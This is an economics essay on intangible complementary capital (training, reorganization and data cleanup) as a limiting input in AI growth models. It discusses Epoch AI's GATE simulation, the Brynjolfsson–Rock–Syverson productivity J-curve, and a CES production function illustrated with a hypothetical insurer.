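# Intangible complementary capital as a limiting stock in AI growth models

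## What complementary capital is and what AI growth simulations leave out

Complementary capital is the stock of redesigned processes, trained staff, data systems and organizational know-how that a firm needs to get value from a new technology. Firms build it with money and working time, usually over years, and it loses value as staff leave and procedures become outdated. It matters for AI forecasts because AI can improve much faster than firms reorganize. If complementary capital is a limiting stock, its slow growth holds output down however fast the other inputs grow, and a simulation that omits it will show the gains from AI too early. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares projections of those gains over the next decade, which range from 0.1% to 30% added to annual growth.

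### One firm and its books

A hypothetical insurer buys access to an AI model to handle claims. The model can read a claim file from the first day, but the files sit in three old databases that use different customer numbers, so the insurer has to clean and merge its data. It then rewrites the claims procedure, because the old one sends every file past two clerks and a supervisor in a fixed order. It also retrains the clerks to check the model's work instead of doing all of it themselves. Even then, a file that the model finishes in a minute waits four days for the supervisor, so the insurer changes its decision rights to let clerks, who could previously only recommend payments, approve those below $5,000 alone.

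| What the insurer pays for | Cost | Treatment in its books |
|---|---|---|
| A year's access to the model | $2.0m | Current expense |
| Software linking the model to the claims system | $3.0m | Investment |
| Cleaning and moving data | $4.0m | Current expense |
| Rewriting procedures | $1.5m | Current expense |
| Training clerks | $2.5m | Current expense |
| Moving decision rights | $1.0m | Current expense |

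Excluding the access fee, the insurer has spent $12 million on things that will last for years, but its balance sheet shows only $3 million of that.

Accountants record a cost as investment when it leaves the firm with an asset that it controls, and they spread that cost over the asset's life. Other costs count against the current year's profit. The linking software qualifies as investment. RSM's *FASB Modernizes the Accounting for Internal-Use Software Costs* (2025) explains that US firms must record such software as an asset once management has authorized the project and committed the funding, and completion is probable. The US standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, adopted that wording in September 2025. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* says it becomes mandatory for all firms in annual periods that begin after 15 December 2027. The new wording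 doesn't change how the rest of the insurer's list is treated. Data conversion, training and software maintenance remain current expenses, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, has much the same effect. In the Australian edition, AASB's *Recognition of an expense* lists training as an expense, along with the cost of "relocating or reorganising part or all of an entity". According to a passage of IAS 38 discussed on the student forum OpenTuition, a firm usually has too little control over its staff's skills to call them an asset. A trained clerk may earn the insurer money for years but can also resign next month. The rule is sensible for people who lend money to insurers but bad for measuring how much the economy is investing.

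National accounts have rules of their own. Statistical offices count software and research as investment, including software that a firm writes for itself, but they too leave out most training and reorganization. Brookings' *Counting AI* traces much of the difficulty of building accurate US accounts to intangible capital, which drives the bulk of investment and growth in some sectors. When the insurer's clerks spend a month in training, the statisticians see the usual wages, fewer finished claims and no new asset. (The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have worked out equations that correct measured productivity for this.)

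### The terms that growth models use

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The exponent α, often about 0.35, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Double capital alone and output goes up by 27%. Double capital and labour together and output doubles.

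A capital stock is what remains of past investment. Every year it loses a share δ to depreciation and gains the new investment I:

K(next year) = (1 − δ) × K + I

At a depreciation rate of 6.5%, a firm with $100 million of capital must invest $6.5 million a year to keep its capital stock constant. A firm with enough cash can double its investment immediately, but it can't double its capital stock that quickly unless the stock is very small.

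The A in the production function is total factor productivity, or TFP. Its growth is the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of measured capital and labour. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, the inputs account for 0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × 1 = 2.05 percentage points, and TFP growth is the remaining 0.95. Because TFP is calculated this way and not observed directly, it includes the effect of any input that statisticians miss, such as complementary capital.

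The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. At an elasticity of 0.5, when one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms raise their use of it relative to the other by only about 5%. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so a bakery with two bakers gains little from a hundredth oven. If the elasticity were above 1, enough ovens could make up for the missing bakers.

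A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are the standard examples. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) assume that AI is another. In their framework, part of AI's effect on labour productivity comes through the way firms use their intangible capital, a channel that many simulations of AI and growth leave out.

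### How GATE turns investment into output

One of the most detailed simulations is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the output pays for more investment.

The loop starts with spending on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. All of it adds to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of hardware and algorithms. Better chip designs improve only the chips bought afterwards, while better algorithms also improve those already in use. The stock of chips loses 30% a year to failure and obsolescence.

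Effective compute then automates tasks, which GATE orders by the amount of training compute AI needs to learn them. Epoch AI's current documentation puts the requirement for automating all economically useful tasks at 10^36.5 operations, with a plausible range from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. AI does roughly 10% of tasks from the start. With the default settings, that share stays constant until training compute reaches about 10^30.5 operations, after which each tenfold increase automates roughly another 15% of all tasks. Running a trained model for longer can replace some of the training. At the limit, using 100,000 times more compute to run the model is equivalent to making the training run about 300 times larger.

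The model uses all compute not needed for training to run "digital workers". Matching one human's work for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The model starts with 10^28 operations a year for digital workers, enough for ten trillion of them on the easiest task or ten thousand on the hardest.

Human and digital workers together make up the labour input. The production function is very like the one above, with an exponent of 0.65 on labour and 0.35 on capital. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker, divides output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to give the average household the best lifetime consumption. By default the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold and that it will eventually cover every task, so it invests heavily in chips.

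### The frictions it does include

GATE includes substantial frictions. Adjustment costs, the output lost when firms install new capital quickly, apply to both chips and ordinary capital, and are severe for chips. With the default values, adding chips at a rate equal to the entire existing stock per year costs ten times what it would without the friction. Adding ordinary capital at that rate costs one and a half times as much. The documentation overstates the ordinary case. In its example, a firm spends 100% of its current stock in a year and loses "around 70%" of the money to adjustment costs, but the equation gives a loss of about 27%, with the other 73% installed. GATE also includes physical limits on chip efficiency and on the heat the planet can shed, though these bind only late in the process.

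Tasks are also complements in GATE, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks AI cannot yet do limit the value of those it can. How much they limit it depends on what happens to displaced workers. GATE assumes by default that they move to the remaining tasks instantly and at no cost, and its alternative setting takes the opposite extreme, in which workers never change tasks.

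A small calculation with the default values shows how much output depends on whether displaced workers move to other tasks. Suppose labour starts out evenly spread over all tasks, AI then supplies unlimited free labour on a third of them, and capital stays fixed. Output rises by 50% if nobody moves and by 95% if everybody moves at once. It less than doubles in both cases, which illustrates the effect of a bottleneck. The 95% figure also requires displaced workers, such as claims clerks, to be fully productive in their next jobs from the first day.

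The ban on changing tasks is one of three frictions that users can switch on. The second is research spillovers, where AI developers do less research because some of its value goes to competitors and the public. The third is investor uncertainty. The planner assigns some probability to automation stalling at, say, 30% of tasks, and invests more cautiously until automation passes that point.

### The growth rates that come out

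Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), put growth during the automation period at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) give a fuller account in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They report that, with default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, and growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, requires automating somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

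With all three optional frictions switched on, growth at 40% automation is 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation, even though the friction settings are strong. The research wedge is 10, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never find different work.

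Potlogea and Ho do not believe the default path. They call its figure for 2027 extremely unlikely to be right, and they want readers to take qualitative lessons from the model, not exact numbers. The investment figures support their caution. In the default run, the planner puts 24% of world output into AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion. The research wedge and investor uncertainty together lower that to around 15%. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts actual US spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, after a doubling.

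Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks matter less than sceptics think, since the frictions they added dampened growth less than they expected. That conclusion may be premature, because none of the three frictions applies to a firm that already has the AI but can't use it yet. The research wedge and investor uncertainty reduce how much society spends on AI, and the ban on changing tasks keeps people out of the work that AI can't do.

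### What is missing

GATE carries seven quantities forward from one year to the next: the human labour force, ordinary capital, the stock of chips, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, the size of the largest training run and total effective compute. None of these is a stock of organizational capital, so the model has no equivalent of the insurer's three databases or its overworked supervisor. Once a task becomes automatable and the planner has the compute to run it, digital workers can start on it everywhere.

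The paper's limitations section acknowledges part of this. It lists "retraining periods, search frictions, and geographic mobility constraints" as missing from the treatment of workers, and warns that the model may therefore overlook temporary unemployment and the cost of upgrading skills. But that passage is about people who lose one task and move to another. The insurer's clerks need retraining even though they keep their jobs, and the firm has to rewrite its procedures even if nobody leaves. A version of GATE with a realistic labour market would still leave out complementary capital. The same section lists data as an omission, but this refers to the data developers use to train models, not the customer records a firm must put in order before a model is useful to it. Potlogea and Ho come closer to acknowledging the gap when they agree with sceptics that GATE does not explicitly model the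 diffusion of technologies into the economy.

GATE's omissions bias its simulated growth in both directions. It holds TFP constant, so AI never speeds up research in general, and Epoch AI expects that including this effect would make growth even faster. But GATE also leaves out regulation and the need for robots to do physical work, and these omissions raise its simulated growth. Adding complementary capital would therefore correct only one of several errors.

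The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, pointed out a related weakness. The model uses a single constant throughout the simulation for how human and AI work complement each other. Golub doubts that this relationship will stay fixed, since AI systems that start with routine work may end up supervising the people they used to assist. He suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions are fragile if the relationship changes. Redesigning jobs around AI is one way firms would change it.

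Little of this has changed since the launch. The documentation as of 4 December 2026 has the same three modules and three optional frictions. TFP is still constant, and a more realistic treatment of productivity is still promised for future versions. In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) wrote that GATE still needed calibrating with real-world data. The economic research Epoch AI lists from May to October 2026 includes no new version of GATE.

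Potlogea and Ho object to adding more frictions because the more bottlenecks a modeller introduces to make the results less extreme, the more the modeller seems to be forcing the answer. Complementary capital is open to this objection because nobody measures the stock directly, so a modeller who wants 3% growth could choose a stock that grows slowly enough to produce it. To answer the objection, modellers need evidence on how quickly firms build the stock and how badly they do without it, gathered without regard to the resulting growth rate.

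Adding an organizational stock to GATE would also be difficult in practice. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GATE has more than forty parameters, its optional frictions can make the simulation especially unstable, and as of February 2026 Epoch AI had shared the code with only a handful of collaborators. The article also reports that when Claude Code rebuilt the model from the paper and the web page, many of the predictions were vastly different from the official ones. An outsider who wants to know how an organizational stock affects the growth path will learn more from a model with a few equations than from trying to add the stock to GATE.

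## How Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson account for unrecorded investment

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, use share prices to estimate the investment that firms' books leave out. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, they may be paying for its trained staff and redesigned procedures too. The economists use the size of that gap to estimate how much investment the statistics miss, and from this how far measured TFP growth is off. They first set out the method in a working paper in October 2018, revised it heavily in January 2020, and published it in a journal in 2021. The numbers differ between versions.

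### A firm that loses output while it invests

The derivation in the 2018 draft starts with a firm whose output depends on its capital K, its labour L, its technology A and also its current investment I:

Y = F(K, L, I, A)

More capital raises output, but more investment lowers it through adjustment costs, which rise more than proportionally with the speed of installation.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer buys software modules at $1,000 each. Installing one more module ties up clerks who would otherwise have handled $2,000 worth of claims, so the module really costs $3,000. The insurer goes ahead only if the installed module adds at least $3,000 to the value of the business, and it keeps buying until the last module is worth exactly what it costs. The value of one more installed unit is its shadow value, λ. With z for the purchase price,

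λ = z + output lost by installing one more unit

The ratio λ/z, which is 3 here, is the intangible multiplier.

The next step is to value the whole firm. If there are several types of capital, the firm's market value V is the sum of the stocks, each multiplied by its shadow value:

V = λ₁ × K₁ + λ₂ × K₂ + …

A firm with $100 million of buildings at a multiplier of 1 and $20 million of software at a multiplier of 3 is therefore worth $160 million, although its balance sheet shows $120 million. The equation assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output and that the firm takes market prices as given. Under those conditions, no profit remains once the firm has paid for its labour and capital, so shareholders own only the capital.

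Besides lost output, unrecorded investment can lift λ above z. The draft gives the example of a firm that must train specialists whenever it buys computers. The training isn't recorded on the balance sheet, but investors pay for it, so each dollar of computers appears to be worth more than a dollar. The draft calls such assets "intangible correlates", and complementary capital fits the description well. In the insurer's case, $3 million of recorded software came with $9 million of data cleaning, training and reorganization. If investors value all of it at cost, the multiplier is 12/3, or 4.

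Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the adjustment costs to the intangible correlates and treat both as an asset, on the grounds that a competitor would have to pay for both to reach the same position. This is reasonable for valuing a firm, but it means that a multiplier of 4 doesn't show how much of the extra $3 is lasting know-how and how much is the cost of installing things quickly.

### Missing output and missing input

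Unrecorded investment makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson gives the example of a firm that pays a team of employees to put up an office building. Statisticians count the building as output. If the firm pays the same team to redesign the organization for AI, statisticians count the wages but no output, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later, the redesigned organization helps produce ordinary goods and services. Statisticians count those but not the organizational capital used to produce them, so productivity looks higher than it is.

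To put this into an equation, let u be unrecorded investment as a share of recorded output:

u = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y)

Here zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of recorded output. If a firm records investment worth 2% of its output and the multiplier is 3, then u is 4%.

Write g for a growth rate and s for labour's share of income. The growth of recorded output is then

g(Y) = (capital's share) × g(K) + s × g(L) − u × g(I) + true TFP growth

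The term with the minus sign represents unrecorded output. When investment grows, firms divert more resources into things that nobody records, which reduces recorded output.

Statisticians usually understate capital's share of income because they calculate it as 1 − s, where s is labour's share. Income has to equal all output, including the unrecorded part, u, so capital's true share is 1 − s + u. Using 1 − s attributes too little growth to capital, and the remainder, u × g(K), is counted in TFP growth, where g(K) is the growth rate of capital.

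Subtracting the standard calculation from the correct one leaves

true − measured TFP growth = u × (g(I) − g(K))

or, written out and added up over all types of capital,

true − measured = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (investment share of output) × (investment growth − capital growth)

A positive result means that measured TFP growth is too low. Unrecorded investment does not affect measured TFP growth if the multiplier is 1 or if investment and capital grow at the same rate.

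### Early years, late years and the steady state

Two invented cases show how the error in measured TFP growth can change sign. In the first, early in the life of a new technology, recorded investment in it is 2% of output and growing by 30% a year, while the capital stock grows by 15%. The multiplier is 3. The error is (3 − 1) × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.006, so official statistics understate TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points. If the official figure is 1.0%, true growth is 1.6%.

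Some years later, investment has reached 4% of output but is growing by only 5% a year, while the stock is still growing by 12%. The error is (3 − 1) × 0.04 × (0.05 − 0.12) = −0.0056. The statistics therefore overstate TFP growth by 0.56 percentage points, so if reported growth is 1.0%, actual growth is 0.44%.

| Phase | Multiplier | Investment share | Investment growth | Capital growth | True minus measured |
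|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 2% | 30% | 15% | +0.60 points |
| Late | 3 | 4% | 5% | 12% | −0.56 points |
| Steady state | 3 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Plotted over time, measured minus true growth dips below zero and then rises above it, which gives the productivity J-curve its name. (Larry Summers pointed out the resemblance to the J-curve in international trade, where a country's trade balance first worsens and then improves after its currency falls.)

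The error eventually disappears because a capital stock can't keep growing faster than investment in it. Suppose the late-phase stock is 100, depreciation is 20% a year, and investment starts at 32 and grows 5% a year. The stock grows by 12% in the first year. In the second, investment rises to 33.6, but it has to cover depreciation on a stock of 112, so growth slows to 10%. After five years the stock is growing by 6.5% a year, and after ten by 5.4%. If unrecorded investment stays at 8% of output, the overstatement shrinks from 0.56 percentage points to 0.12 and then to 0.03. Firms are still investing heavily in things that nobody records, but the missing output and the missing input now almost cancel.

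They don't cancel perfectly in the later versions of the accounting. The January 2020 revision measures true TFP growth against all output, recorded and unrecorded, which gives

true = (1 − η) × measured + η × (g(I) − g(K))

where η is the unrecorded share of all output. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, presents the same formula to an Australian workshop. In the steady state of the example, η is about 7.4%, so a measured TFP growth rate of 1% is still too high by 0.07 points. The changes to the other two cases are just as slight. At the same measured rate, the early error becomes 0.54 points instead of 0.60 and the late one 0.59 instead of 0.56.

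US firms have invested in research and development at a stable rate for decades, so it is close to a steady state. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that correcting for the intangibles attached to R&D lowers the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by only 1.6%, even though each dollar of R&D goes with roughly another dollar of unrecorded assets. A small error in measured TFP therefore doesn't mean that the stock of unrecorded assets is small.

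### Estimating the multiplier from share prices

Investment shares and growth rates come from official data, but the multiplier does not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it with a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which a set of quantities best predicts another. They predict each firm's market value from its total recorded assets and its stock of R&D:

market value = constant + β₁ × total assets + β₂ × R&D stock + industry and year effects

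The coefficient β₂ is the multiplier for R&D. If two companies are alike except that one has $10 million more R&D, and investors value that company at $20 million more, β₂ is 2. Leaving a relevant variable out of a regression biases the coefficients of the variables correlated with it. Researchers normally try to avoid this bias, but this method uses its size as the estimate of the unrecorded asset.

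The data cover publicly traded US companies from the early 1960s to 2017. Market value is the firm's share price times the number of shares, plus its debt and preferred stock. The researchers build the R&D stock by adding up past spending and subtracting depreciation. In some versions of the regression they do the same with overheads (selling, general and administrative expenses), a rough proxy for organizational capital.

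In the 2018 draft, which uses about 665,500 observations, each $1 of R&D is associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value. In the January 2020 revision, which uses about 268,000 observations, the range is $1.51 to $2.84. The low end of each range comes from the most demanding specification, which includes overheads and compares each firm only with itself over time. The coefficient on total assets is within 0.02 of 1 in every specification of both versions, so investors appear to value ordinary recorded assets dollar for dollar.

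The revision states that all its R&D coefficients are significantly larger than 1, but the lowest is 1.51 with a standard error of 0.28. That is less than two standard errors above 1, so it misses the usual threshold for significance.

The evidence is thinner for computer hardware and software, which matter more for AI. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had no firm-level data on either, so they assumed multipliers of 10 rather than estimating them. Their main support is a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital. The standard error was about $4, so the data are compatible with anything from $4 to $20.

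### The 15.9% result

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official measure after correcting for intangibles related to hardware and software. The 2018 draft gives the same figure for a different year.

| Result | October 2018 draft | January 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted TFP above official level, end of 2004 | 15.9% | 11.3% |
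| Adjusted TFP above official level, end of 2017 | 22% | 15.9% |
| Gap due to software, start of 2017 | 18.2% | 12.4% |
| Gap due to hardware, end of 2016 | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| TFP growth missed because of software, end of 2016 | 0.86 points | 0.30 points |

Software accounts for most of the gap in both versions because investment in it has grown much faster than investment in capital generally. Hardware investment has slowed, and by the end of the period the intangibles associated with it were causing official figures to overstate TFP growth slightly, as expected in the later part of a J-curve.

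The 15.9% depends heavily on the assumed multiplier of 10. In the formula, the error is proportional to λ/z − 1, so a multiplier of 4, at the bottom of the plausible range, would cut the gap to roughly 5 or 6%. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson acknowledge this problem by also plotting their results for multipliers of 5, 3 and 2. The gap widens over time in every case, so its existence is much better supported than its size.

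A large gap in the level of TFP also doesn't explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004, which was one of the puzzles the authors set out to examine. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. In the January 2020 revision the adjusted rate falls from 2.20% to 0.71%. That is a bigger drop, 1.49 points against 1.23. The statistics missed more growth before the slowdown than after it, and for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown it would have had to be the other way round. (A multiplier that rose over the years could change this, but the calculation for hardware and software keeps it constant.)

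Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, estimate the software multiplier instead of assuming it, using data on listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, official statistics miss up to 1.4 percentage points of annual TFP growth because of software intangibles. Adding R&D and organizational capital raises the maximum to 1.6 points, in 2019. The effects are much smaller in the other four countries. British organizational capital is the clearest example of a complete J-curve, with TFP growth understated by as much as 0.8 points and then overstated after 2018.

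The researchers don't observe how much software each company owns, so they multiply its total assets by the average software share in its industry and add an allowance for subscriptions. When a country's multiplier is below 1, they treat it as an anomaly and replace it with the estimate for all five countries together. This method rules out a negative correction, though they report that setting those multipliers to 1 instead doesn't change their conclusions. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they study only listed firms, while Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, find the distortion strongest among small and young firms.

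### How much AI investment could be hiding

The 2018 draft includes a calculation for AI, and the January 2020 revision repeats it. US GDP grew by 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017. The difference of 0.55 percentage points, applied to the 2017 GDP of $19.5 trillion, is $107 billion. Recorded corporate investment in AI in 2016 was between $26 billion and $39 billion. For unrecorded AI investment to make up the $107 billion, firms would have had to spend 2.7 (107/39) to 4.1 (107/26) times as much on intangibles as on recorded AI investment. The ratio λ/z also counts the recorded dollar, so it would be 3.7 to 5.1. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson consider that plausible, given the estimate of about 12 for computers.

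The calculation works for a single year but not for the whole slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson state in the draft that unrecorded investment would need to average $107 billion a year over 2010–2017 to explain all of it. But, as in the steady-state argument, a constant $107 billion of missing output lowers the level of GDP by 0.55% and hardly affects its growth after the first year. To take 0.55 points off growth every year, the missing amount would have to rise by about $107 billion each year. By 2017 it would be around $750 billion, which is implausible because it is 19 times even the higher estimate of recorded AI investment. They also doubt that AI explains much of the slowdown before 2017, because AI investment had been several times smaller only a few years earlier.

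Syverson does the calculation more carefully for Australia, where forecasters expected AI investment of $1.9 billion in 2022. If each of those dollars comes with $5 of intangibles, GDP is about 0.4% higher than the official figure. This estimate is of the level of output in one year and does not depend on any claim about growth.

The correction is still hard to update, even though AI spending has become much larger since then. Most firms rent AI by subscription and record the fee as a current expense, as the insurer did with its $2 million for access. The method works by multiplying recorded investment. If the insurer had needed no linking software, it would have recorded no investment, and the method would have missed the $9 million it spent on reorganizing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that they can't measure intangibles that are uncorrelated with recorded assets. Bounfour and colleagues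 try to avoid this problem by converting 3% of overheads into software assets, a share they take from a Japanese business survey and apply to all five countries.

In the 2026 essay, Syverson says it is too early to tell with much precision where AI is on its J-curve. US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s, but the acceleration began while AI investment was still small. For earlier technologies, the period of understatement could last well over a decade.

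### Whether a high share price is evidence of hidden capital

The method depends on treating the gap between market value and recorded assets as capital, but the gap could have other sources. Suppose a company has $100 million of recorded capital and investors value it at $300 million. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would infer a multiplier of 3 and $200 million of unrecorded assets. But if the company has little competition and earns an extra $10 million a year from high prices, that income is worth about $100 million at a discount rate of 10%. The unrecorded assets are then $100 million, the multiplier is 2, and the correction to TFP growth is half as large.

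Investor optimism has the same effect. If a debt-free company's share price rises by half in a year because investors have become excited about AI, its estimated multiplier also rises by half, even if the company has done no extra training. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the R&D multiplier separately for each year, it varies a good deal, and faster than firms acquire and lose know-how. The 2018 draft describes this variation as consistent with overall stock market valuations.

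Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson openly assume that markets price companies correctly on average. They describe their coefficients as prices associated with assets, not as proof that intangibles cause high valuations. Some evidence supports their approach. Ordinary assets have a coefficient of almost exactly 1, so investors are not overpaying for everything companies own. The R&D multiplier also stays above 1 in regressions that include firm and year effects, which remove permanent differences in value between companies, such as those due to a long-standing monopoly, and booms that lift all shares in a given year. They also report results with the multiplier set to 2, 3 and 5, for readers who distrust the estimated value.

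This deals with market power that stays the same over time, but not with market power that grows along with the investment. A drug company whose research produces patents gains R&D capital and monopoly profits together, and no regression of this kind can separate them. The same is true of a software platform that becomes more dominant with every system it builds. The safeguards also apply only to the R&D regressions, not to the multiplier of 10 behind the 15.9%.

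Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, allow for both explanations at once. They study why US investment has been weak despite high valuations, and they split the gap between the two into the value of installed intangibles, the excess profits (or "rents") that physical capital earns, and the rents that intangibles earn. The terms involving intangibles matter a great deal, especially in fast-growing sectors, and they caution against explaining the gap by rents alone. This supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues against the view that high valuations reflect only market power. It also counts against taking the multiplier at face value, because the rents that intangibles earn are not capital that a firm has built. An estimated multiplier is best treated as an upper limit on complementary capital whenever rents or optimism are likely, as they are for large technology companies.

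The same doubt applies to Bounfour and colleagues' finding that the United States is nearly alone in having a large J-curve. They infer that European and Japanese firms are reluctant to make expensive organizational changes. But the United States also has the world's most highly valued technology companies, and high valuations would produce large multipliers there whatever caused the valuations.

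### Mismeasured output and delayed output

Even with a perfect multiplier, the accounting would only correct the record of what the economy has already produced. When the insurer's clerks spend a month in training, the accounting adds the value of that training to output, which the statisticians had mismeasured by leaving it out. But when a claim waits four days for a supervisor, the output is delayed, and no correction to the statistics can recover it because nobody has produced it yet.

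Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson distinguish delayed benefits from mismeasured productivity. Syverson attributes to their earlier work the argument that a technology's benefits arrive late because firms must first invent and install its complements, and calls the J-curve a phenomenon of mismeasurement. Delay and mismeasurement often occur together, since firms that are reorganizing have both unfinished procedures and unrecorded investment, but one can occur without the other. If every firm bought AI and reorganized nothing, there would be no unrecorded investment, the multiplier would be 1 and official TFP growth would be exactly right. That growth might also be very low, because the old procedures would limit what the AI could contribute.

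The equations don't show whether a stock is merely useful or whether AI can't work without it. They weight each input's growth by its current share of income, which is the same whether or not another input could easily replace that one. The formula doesn't include the elasticity of substitution, which determines how much output an economy loses when AI improves quickly and complementary capital doesn't.

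To get from market values to a correction for the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that the hidden stock grows at the same rate as recorded capital. They argue that firms have to make the two kinds of investment together. The assumption may be close enough to the truth for software over several decades. But complementary capital can be a limiting stock for AI only if it falls behind, with firms acquiring AI faster than they learn to use it, and the assumption excludes that case.

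A modeller also can't use the multiplier directly as a measure of the stock in a simulation such as GATE. Part of it reflects adjustment costs, which GATE already includes, so treating all of it as complementary capital would count some of those costs twice. Adding the unrecorded investment back to GDP would raise the reported level of output without slowing the simulated growth of AI's contribution. To represent the delay, a model needs a production function in which complementary capital is an input alongside AI labour and a shortage of it reduces what the AI can produce.

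## How the stock enters a growth model and limits output

The simplest production function of this kind has two inputs, AI labour (X) and complementary capital (B). The model below combines standard parts of growth theory, but no published paper contains it in exactly this form. Its round numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

### The equations

Output follows a constant-elasticity function:

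Y = [½ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and complementary capital. Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. Each input has a weight of one half, so each earns half of all income at the start. Human labour and ordinary capital stay constant.

The formula is simpler than it looks. At an elasticity of 0.5 it reduces to

Y = 2XB / (X + B)

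and at an elasticity of 1 it becomes √(X × B), which has the same form as the standard function of capital and labour, with both exponents at one half.

Complementary capital accumulates by the same rule as ordinary capital, with its own depreciation rate δ and its own investment I_B:

B(next year) = (1 − δ) × B + I_B

If δ is 20%, an insurer that stops training its clerks and updating its procedures has 80% of its stock left after one year and 33% after five.

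That investment has to come out of the economy's output, which gives a resource constraint:

Y = C + I_B + I_X + I_K

Output is divided among consumption (C), spending on compute (I_X), investment in ordinary capital (I_K) and investment in the intangible stock B (I_B). When clerks spend a month in training, the claims they would have handled count as part of I_B. To build more B, an economy must therefore consume less, buy fewer chips or put up fewer buildings. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has the same structure for AI capital and physical capital. Each stock has its own law of motion, and investment in the two adds up to output minus consumption.

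The closest precedent is Basu and Fernald's model of computers in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, first published in 2007. They combine IT capital and complementary capital in a constant-elasticity function and assume that neither can easily replace the other. Firms divide their output between goods for sale and investment in the complementary stock. Basu and Fernald use the model to interpret past productivity data, not to simulate the future.

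Industry data give some support to the claim that building the stock reduces output. Across 40 US industries, those whose IT capital grew fast in 1987–2000 had a larger increase in TFP growth after 2000. Among industries with similar past investment, those still adding IT quickly after 2000 did worse, as would be expected if they were diverting staff to reorganization.

The evidence is weaker outside the United States. *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth*, a 2003 paper by Basu, Fernald and colleagues, tested an earlier version of the model on American and British industries. In a published comment, the economist Olivier Blanchard judged that the model worked decently for the United States and extremely poorly for the United Kingdom.

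Blanchard also doubted that reorganizing reduces output much. In American general-merchandise stores, sales per hour grew by 3.4% a year in 1987–1995 and by 6.7% in 1995–1999, and a McKinsey study attributed more than two-thirds of the increase to reorganization. Blanchard saw no sign that output or profits dipped while the stores reorganized. An older study found steady improvement after mergers, though Blanchard conceded that a merger may not resemble a reorganization around new technology. If building B takes as few resources as these cases suggest, I_B is small in the resource constraint, and a shortage of money is unlikely to be why the stock grows slowly.

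### A hundredfold rise in AI labour

Suppose AI labour rises from 1 to 100 while complementary capital stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises from 1 to 2 × 100 × 1 / 101, or 1.98, which is not quite double. The result depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output at X = 100, B = 1 | Output as X grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
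| 0.8 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 30.25 | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 2, AI labour can largely replace the missing procedures and training, and output rises thirtyfold. Below 1, the stock of complementary capital caps output. At 0.5, raising AI labour from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 1% to output, while doubling complementary capital from 1 to 2 raises output from 1.98 to 3.92. For the insurer, a model that reads files ten times faster adds almost no finished claims while each file still waits four days for a supervisor, but a second supervisor nearly doubles the number finished.

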